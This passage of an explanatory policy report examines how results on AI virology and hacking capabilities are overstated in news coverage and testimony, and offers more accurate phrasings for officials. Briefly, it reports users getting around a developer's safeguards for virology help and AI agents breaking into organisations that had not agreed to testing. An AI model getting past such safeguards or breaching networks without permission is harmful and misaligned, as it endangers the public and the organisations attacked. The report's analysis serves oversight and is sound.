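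Other outlets drew on the letter's sentence about knowledge barriers. Quartz (2026) wrote that AI is advancing quickly enough to "dismantle" these barriers, while the signatories said only that they might "meaningfully erode". Quartz's claim is stronger, because an eroded barrier still stops some people. Quartz also called this concern "central to the letter's argument", which is hard to reconcile with the signatories' statement that the case for screening doesn't depend on a view of AI.

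The largest change is in the headline of a Fortune article published on 5 June, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In it, the chief executives warn Congress that AI "is making it too easy" to design and create bioweapons. This turns the letter's future possibility into a present fact. It also adds designing and making weapons, while the signatories had written about knowledge.

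Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army who signed the letter, also changed the claim when she wrote about it the next day. Her phrase "many PhD-level virologists" is more cautious than the letter's wording, but she adds that AI is sharing with "a wider pool of users" lessons that would once have taken researchers years in a lab to learn. That comes close to the novice claim. The VCT shows that models can answer questions about such lessons, but the trials described earlier found that novices often couldn't make good use of the answers.

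Some publications described the letter without strengthening its claims. The newsletter of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2026) summarised it as being about the convergence of AI and biotechnology and the growing demand for synthetic DNA, and did not mention virologists. In July, Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quoted the full sentence about knowledge barriers, including the words "real possibility".

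But Nextgov's article was about a different policy, on federal funding for risky biological research, so a sentence written to support checks on DNA orders became evidence in another debate. Under that policy, the White House didn't ban funding for biological research that uses AI, and it planned a group of officials from several agencies to monitor developments.

### How Congress's own researchers describe the issue

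The Congressional Research Service writes neutral briefings for members of Congress and their staff. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, covers many of the same topics as Pannu's testimony and the letter, but does not compare AI with human experts.

The analysts write that a model might give a person uplift in biology. They add that AI-produced designs may not work, and that someone has to make and test them before anyone knows whether they are useful or dangerous. They report that some people expect AI to speed up biology a great deal, while others play down its current abilities. They quote the open letter's request for mandatory screening but leave out its sentence on virologists.

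Their most concrete example of misuse is Anthropic's report of users who got around its safeguards. They include the company's statements that these people were "working scientists" and that it did not assert that they meant harm. Legislators can learn more from this report than from a test score about who tries to use the models and how, but a handful of cases can't show how much the models helped.

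Because the briefing leaves the comparison out, a member who reads nothing else won't learn that leading models now answer hard virology questions better than virologists do, which is well supported and relevant. A witness can include the result without exaggerating it, as Pannu did by naming the test and then describing others on which models trail. Still, the briefing shows that Congress can discuss every major proposal in this area without the comparison.

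### Do the proposals need the strong reading?

None of the main proposals depends on the strong reading of the result, which is that a novice with a chatbot can now do a virologist's work.

| Proposal | Who makes it | What has to be true | Does it need the strong reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory screening of DNA orders | The letter's signatories, Pannu | Some people who want to build a virus would have to buy DNA | No |
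| Tests of new models before release | Inglesby, in Chow's article | A new model might be dangerous, and nobody can tell without testing it | No |
| Virology help only for vetted users | Hendrycks, in Chow's article | The model's help would be useful to somebody who might misuse it | Only in part |
| Checks on specialised biological AI models | Pannu | Such models could help to design more dangerous pathogens | No, and the VCT tests a different kind of model |
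| Limits on access to some pathogen data | Pannu | Somebody could train a dangerous biological model on the data | No |
| Better preparation for pandemics | Clarke | There will be another pandemic, whatever its cause | No |

Screening is the clearest case, because people proposed it long before any chatbot was tested on virology. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's text, scientists published ways to rebuild viruses from strands of DNA more than two decades ago, and DNA companies set up a voluntary screening scheme in 2009. The federal government issued a screening framework for researchers with federal funding in April 2024, a year before the VCT came out. President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, about two weeks after TIME's story. His order is a poor example of a headline changing policy, because the earlier framework was already in place.

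Screening is useful because a digital sequence can't infect anyone. A person who wants to build a virus needs physical genetic material, and if they order it, the company can refuse. This is true whether the buyer is an expert who has never used a chatbot or a beginner who depends on one. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* offers direct evidence of gaps in the voluntary system. In several studies, testers found that a determined buyer can get hazardous sequences by ordering from companies that screen badly or not at all. These studies tested what a screening law would change, so they support the proposal much better than a virology quiz could.

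AI can still affect how useful screening is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person a year has the skill and the desire to order dangerous DNA, and that screening catches 80% of such orders.

| Invented case | Dangerous orders a year | Stopped by screening | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives no help | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| AI gives four more people the skill | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| AI also helps buyers disguise their orders, so that screening catches only 40% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

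In the first row, screening already prevents four attempts every five years, which may be enough to justify it if it is cheap. If the strong reading is true, as in the second row, the same rule prevents five times as many. A legislator who doubts the strong reading can therefore support screening but see less urgency. Similarly, the signatories rely on AI for part of their case for acting quickly, but not for their case for screening itself. They write that the need is urgent because the technology is changing so fast, and they want Congress to act in its current session.

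The third row involves a different claim about AI that matters more for the design of a screening law. The Congressional Research Service cites the National Institute of Standards and Technology for the concern that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools don't recognise. If so, a law that fixed today's screening methods in place would soon be out of date. Unlike a model's score on the VCT, tests in which people or models try to get disguised sequences past the screening software can show how likely this is.

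The case for requiring tests before release also depends very little on the VCT. Inglesby told Chow that developers should have to check that a new model won't "produce pandemic-level outcomes", and he thought it wrong that only the most conscientious companies were doing this. Uncertainty about whether models can turn novices into virologists is a reason for such a rule, because there would be less need to test if everyone already knew they could.

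Hendrycks's proposal to vet users depends more on who benefits from the models. If the models help only people with training, vetting would still catch trained people who have no legitimate reason to ask, but it would also shut out many novices who pose no danger. Stronger evidence that the models help novices would strengthen the case for vetting. In April 2025, Hendrycks told Chow that companies without good safeguards within six months would be "reckless". That deadline fits the strong reading better than it fits the evidence available at the time.

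Two of Pannu's recommendations concern AI models that scientists train on genetic sequences, protein structures and similar data, and use to design biological parts. She thinks the risks of these models get too little attention compared with those of chatbots. The exaggerated claim could hurt these recommendations, because a legislator who remembers only that "AI beats virologists" might regulate chatbots and assume that this also addressed the risks of biological design models.

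Hacking raises the same question about proposals and evidence. On 4 June 2026, the day after the letter came out, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on how frontier models are "reshaping" cybersecurity, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). A member can support stronger defences because AI is changing cybersecurity, without believing that it is better than human hackers. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere a few weeks later were a more direct reason for such defences than any ranking of AI against people.

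Neither the letter's signatories nor Pannu asks for a measure that depends on the strong reading. A bill banning the public release of every model that outscored virologists on a written test would depend on it, because its supporters would have to show that such a score makes ordinary users dangerous.

On 5 November 2026, the White House released a national policy on screening. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from certified suppliers, which must check both customers and sequences. The policy places duties on DNA companies and their customers, but not necessarily on AI developers. It covers less than the letter asked for, because buyers without federal funding can still use a supplier that doesn't screen.

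The analysts describe the letter and the policy one after the other, but they don't claim that the letter led to the policy. The president had ordered new screening rules a year before anyone signed the letter. Congress had not yet written the policy into law, which the briefing lists as something that members may consider. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an essay in The Scientist by one of the signatories, welcomes a California bill with similar requirements but still calls for a single federal standard with real enforcement, since a buyer can get around one state's rules by ordering from another.

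## How can the result be stated accurately to an official?

A witness at a hearing may have only a sentence or two for the virology result, and the officials who hear it will probably never read the study. An accurate statement covers six points:

- The task, in plain words. "Answered written questions about failed experiments" is hard to mistake for laboratory work. Technical wording is easier to misread. In AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, an article on the test's release, models outperform most virologists in "troubleshooting practical work in wet labs".
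- The model and the date. Without them, listeners will apply the result to whatever chatbot they use, which may be much weaker or much stronger.
- The number of experts and their conditions. About three dozen people who each worked alone are not the whole profession. The number is also easy to get wrong, because AI Frontiers mentions 57 virologists, who helped to develop the test.
- Both absolute scores. From 44% and 22%, a listener can tell that the model did twice as well as the experts and still got most questions wrong. A percentile shows neither.
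- What the researchers did not test. For the VCT, nobody handled a virus and no novice took part.
- The best direct evidence of a real-world effect. Officials mostly want to know about harm, and if the speaker leaves this out, they will guess it from the test score.

One developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* covers several of these points in a few lines. It limits its virology result to the questions without images, warns that this is not a score on the full test, and gives the experts' score on the same questions. It counts 279 questions in the full test, 172 of them with images, but the test had 322 questions in April 2025. A speaker should therefore take the number of questions and the score from the same document.

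### "94% of virologists"

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at SecureBio, summarise the VCT result as a model that can "outperform 94% of expert virologists, even within their sub-areas of specialization". It could be rewritten at three lengths:

- Headline: AI model beat most virologists on written questions about failed experiments.
- For a hearing: In April 2025, OpenAI's model o3 got 44% of a set of written questions about failed virus experiments right, while about three dozen virologists, each working alone in their own field, averaged 22%. Nobody did laboratory work for this test, and when beginners tried such work in a later trial, AI gave them no clear advantage, although the trial was too small to rule one out.
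- For a briefing: The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 written questions about what went wrong in virology experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% of them completely right. About three dozen virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own fields, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and access to the internet but not to AI or colleagues. o3 outscored 94% of them. Models released in 2026 have scored between 52% and 61% on versions of the test. The test does not measure whether a beginner can use the answers. In a 2025 trial, 5.2% of novices with AI completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate, and no published trial appears to have tested 2026 models in the same way.

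The 94% appears only in the briefing, where the reader has just seen o3's accuracy and can't confuse the two. "Expert virologists" becomes "virologists" because some were still doctoral students. "Beat" is in the past tense because the result comes from one model on one occasion. "Working alone" is included because a team would probably have scored much higher. The last sentences of the hearing and briefing versions come from the trial by Hong and colleagues. They include the trial's weakness as well as its result because "AI gave no advantage" would also be an exaggeration.

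### "An AI agent outperforms human hackers"

Desmarais's headline about ARTEMIS, which put the agent's price at €15 an hour, could become:

- Headline: AI agent outscored nine of ten professional hackers on a university network.
- For a hearing: In a study published in December 2025, an AI agent scored 95 points for the security flaws it found on a university's network, more than nine of ten hired professionals but fewer than the best, who scored 111. The university's staff let suspicious activity through during the test, but in 2026 AI agents broke into at least four organisations that had not agreed to any test.
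- For a briefing: Researchers had an AI agent called ARTEMIS and ten paid professionals look for security flaws on Stanford University's live network. ARTEMIS found 9 valid flaws and scored 95.2 points. The winning professional found 13 and scored 111.4. This version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour to run, and a version that cost $18 an hour outscored five of the ten professionals. The group was too small for a statistical test, and the university's IT staff approved actions that they would normally have blocked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations. These break-ins show that agents can get into real networks, but not how often an attempt succeeds.

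"Nine of ten" replaces "human hackers" and is better than "90%", which hides how small the group was. The short versions omit the price because the cheap agent was not the one that came second. The detail about approved actions comes from the limitations in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*.

In this case the direct evidence makes the statement more worrying. A witness who mentioned only the study's limits would leave officials too relaxed.

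### "PhD-level"

According to the UK AI Security Institute, models have "far surpassed PhD-level experts on some domain-specific expertise" and exceed its expert baseline for open-ended questions by up to 60%. A more exact version would be:

- Headline: Best AI models outscore specialists on biology questions, UK institute finds.
- For a hearing: On the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions, people with a doctorate or similar experience averaged 38%, and by late 2025 the best model scored about 61%. The questions involved no laboratory work, but the institute also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus.
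- For a briefing: The UK AI Security Institute tests models on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques in biology and chemistry. Its human scores, 38% for biology and 48% for chemistry, come from people with a doctorate or an equivalent, such as four years in biosecurity policy. A model first passed the biology score in 2024, and by the end of 2025 the best had reached about 61%. The institute considers knowledge alone "far from sufficient" for the support that PhD researchers give in a laboratory. It found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. In a separate trial of laboratory work, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks.

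"PhD-level" describes a score on a set of questions as if it were a qualification. Universities award PhDs for original research, which these questions don't test. The rewritten versions instead specify the questions and the group of people the model was compared with.

The 61% figure is a calculation. It assumes that "up to 60%" is a relative gap, like the UK AI Security Institute's 90% for troubleshooting, and that it refers to biology, where the institute describes the models' lead as larger than in chemistry. A witness should get the exact score from the institute before citing a figure in a hearing.

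The finding about plans comes from Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, which also reports that the institute tested this ability in a real laboratory. Restating the finding as "five times as likely to make a virus" would be inaccurate, because a person with a feasible plan still has to carry it out.

### "So can anyone now make a virus?"

A draft answer:

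> No study has shown that. In 2025, models answered hard virology questions better than most virologists, but only about 6% of novices completed the main tasks in the largest laboratory trial, with or without AI. We don't know how much 2026 models would help a novice or someone who is already trained. That is enough reason to test new models before release and to pay for new trials, but not to treat every user as a potential bioweapon maker.

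The official may point out that the UK institute's internal studies found that novices "can succeed" at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, as Transformer also reports. It would then be useful to ask how many novices in those studies succeeded without a model, as some did in the 2025 trial.

The official may also have read in August 2026 that AI had created new viruses. According to the Hindustan Times, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genetic sequences to design 16 working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The experiment is not evidence of what a novice can do with ChatGPT, because specialists carried it out in a laboratory using a different kind of model. People also dispute how new the viruses were. eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, compares the work to training a model on many copies of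 one poem, giving it the opening lines and then praising it for writing poetry.

### "Is this hype?"

A draft answer:

> The test result is real, and models have beaten experts on other biology tests too. The hype is in treating success at answering questions as an ability to make weapons. Nobody has demonstrated that ability or ruled it out, and specialists disagree about how close it is. The evidence justifies precautions and better measurements, but we can't use it to predict when an attack will happen.

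Experts disagree widely about the risk. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk relatively limited, though he thinks specialised biology models could change this, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which helped to build the VCT, told The Irish Times that he was anticipating a major AI-related disruption in biology within a year, potentially "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". An official should hear both as expert opinions.

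Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* recommends saying openly that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a bioweapons project by itself, obtained materials for one, made a dangerous pathogen without supervision or released one. The article also argues that the inquiry shouldn't end there, because AI could still make an attack easier for people who want to carry one out.

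The Irish Times reports that University of Cambridge research found Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including to design explosive devices. This is evidence about who uses the models, but it doesn't show that the models can turn a novice into a virologist.

### "What should we do?"

A draft answer:

Officials should start with measures that are worth having even if chatbots help novices very little, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. They should also require developers to test new models before release, so that the riskier ones get stronger safeguards. We don't know how much each measure lowers the risk, so officials should fund laboratory trials with current models and revise the rules when the results come in. The evidence doesn't support banning every model that outscores virologists.

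According to the Hindustan Times, RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining several: restricting access, screening the materials an attacker would need, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks.

Governments have begun to act on several of these points. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to speed up medical research and will also work to prevent misuse. In the United States, new rules on ordering synthetic DNA drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a summary of a Science article in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. An official could ask each programme to publish what it learns about uplift, which is the largest gap in the evidence.

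### Do caveats cost attention?

A press officer might object that nobody will report the careful version. The best test of this is a trial by Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*. They randomly assigned 312 health press releases from nine British press offices to receive one, both or neither of two suggested changes. One change matched the headline and main claims to the evidence, for example by writing "may increase" when a study had found only a correlation. The other added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices were free to refuse the changes.

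News organisations covered 55% of the press releases assigned to the first change and 55% of the others. For the second change, the figures were 53% and 56%. Adams and colleagues reported no evidence that either change reduced coverage.

That conclusion needs the same care as "no significant difference" in the laboratory trial. The 55% result is compatible with anything between a fall to about 46% and a rise to about 61%. The range for the added sentence is about 50% to 57%, so a small loss is quite possible. The groups' texts were also similar, because many press officers were already writing cautiously. Among releases on observational studies, 91% of the main claims were cautious in the groups that received the first suggestion, compared with 82% in the groups that didn't.

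When the researchers compared press releases by their final content instead of by random assignment, those with a statement about cause and effect got more coverage (66% against 52%). Press officers may have added these caveats to more interesting studies, so the difference doesn't show that caveats attract journalists.

Most other evidence also suggests that caveats do not reduce coverage or interest. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 996 press releases and found no drop in coverage for those with caveats, but it only observed what press offices chose to write. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) reports four experiments. In three, readers judged the researchers to be more cautious when a story had a caveat,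 and found the story just as interesting. In the fourth, caveats made no difference to which press releases journalism students chose for a mock newsroom. The paper also cites one observational study that found slightly less coverage for releases with caveats.

How far this applies to AI is uncertain. Adams and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other kinds of cautious claims but say this "remains to be confirmed". A story about wine and cancer stays mostly the same when "increases" becomes "may increase", but changing "in the lab" to "on written questions" removes much of what made the virology story exciting, so the loss of coverage could be larger. Officials at a hearing are already listening, though, and each of the two-sentence versions above takes about half a minute to read aloud.

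The trial also suggests putting the caution in the main claim. When a press release included a statement about cause and effect, only 20% of news stories had one. But for observational studies, 64% of news stories made a cautious main claim when the press release did, compared with 34% when it didn't. A witness should therefore put "written questions" in the main sentence, where a reporter who quotes the result is likely to keep it. First impressions are also difficult to correct. Bott and colleagues describe experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, then learned that the closet was empty, and still mentioned the cylinders when asked about the cause.

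### Can caveats delay action or bury a warning?

Some people worry that an official who hears "we don't know" will wait for certainty before acting. They could be right, since none of these studies measured what officials do. Each draft answer above therefore names a decision that makes sense despite the uncertainty.

Too many caveats can also hide the finding. This invented sentence, for example, is true but uninformative: "Although more research is needed, some models may, under certain conditions, perform comparably to some specialists on some tasks." An official who read it would not learn that o3 scored twice as high as the virologists. A caveat is worth including if leaving it out could change the official's decision. Omitting the fact that nobody did laboratory work could change it, but omitting the difference between the questions with and without images probably couldn't, so that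 detail can wait for the briefing.

Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* argues that stock phrases such as "a single study showed" can still leave readers too certain. Its example is a reassuring claim from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when many news organisations reported that masks were unnecessary without adding that their potential was not well understood. Readers then saw the advice change.

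Reassuring claims about AI and biology need caveats for the same reason. People often cite novices' lack of tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on that barrier because they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They and their colleagues have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so this is an informed judgement, but it isn't a measurement of what novices can do with AI. Kaelber also thinks some biologists encourage complacency by being dismissive of AI-designed viruses.

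A witness who drops the words "written questions" overstates the risk, but a caveat can also mislead once it is out of date. "Novices with AI did no better in the laboratory" describes models from mid-2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled those novices. A witness who repeats the result in 2027 without its date would understate the risk.
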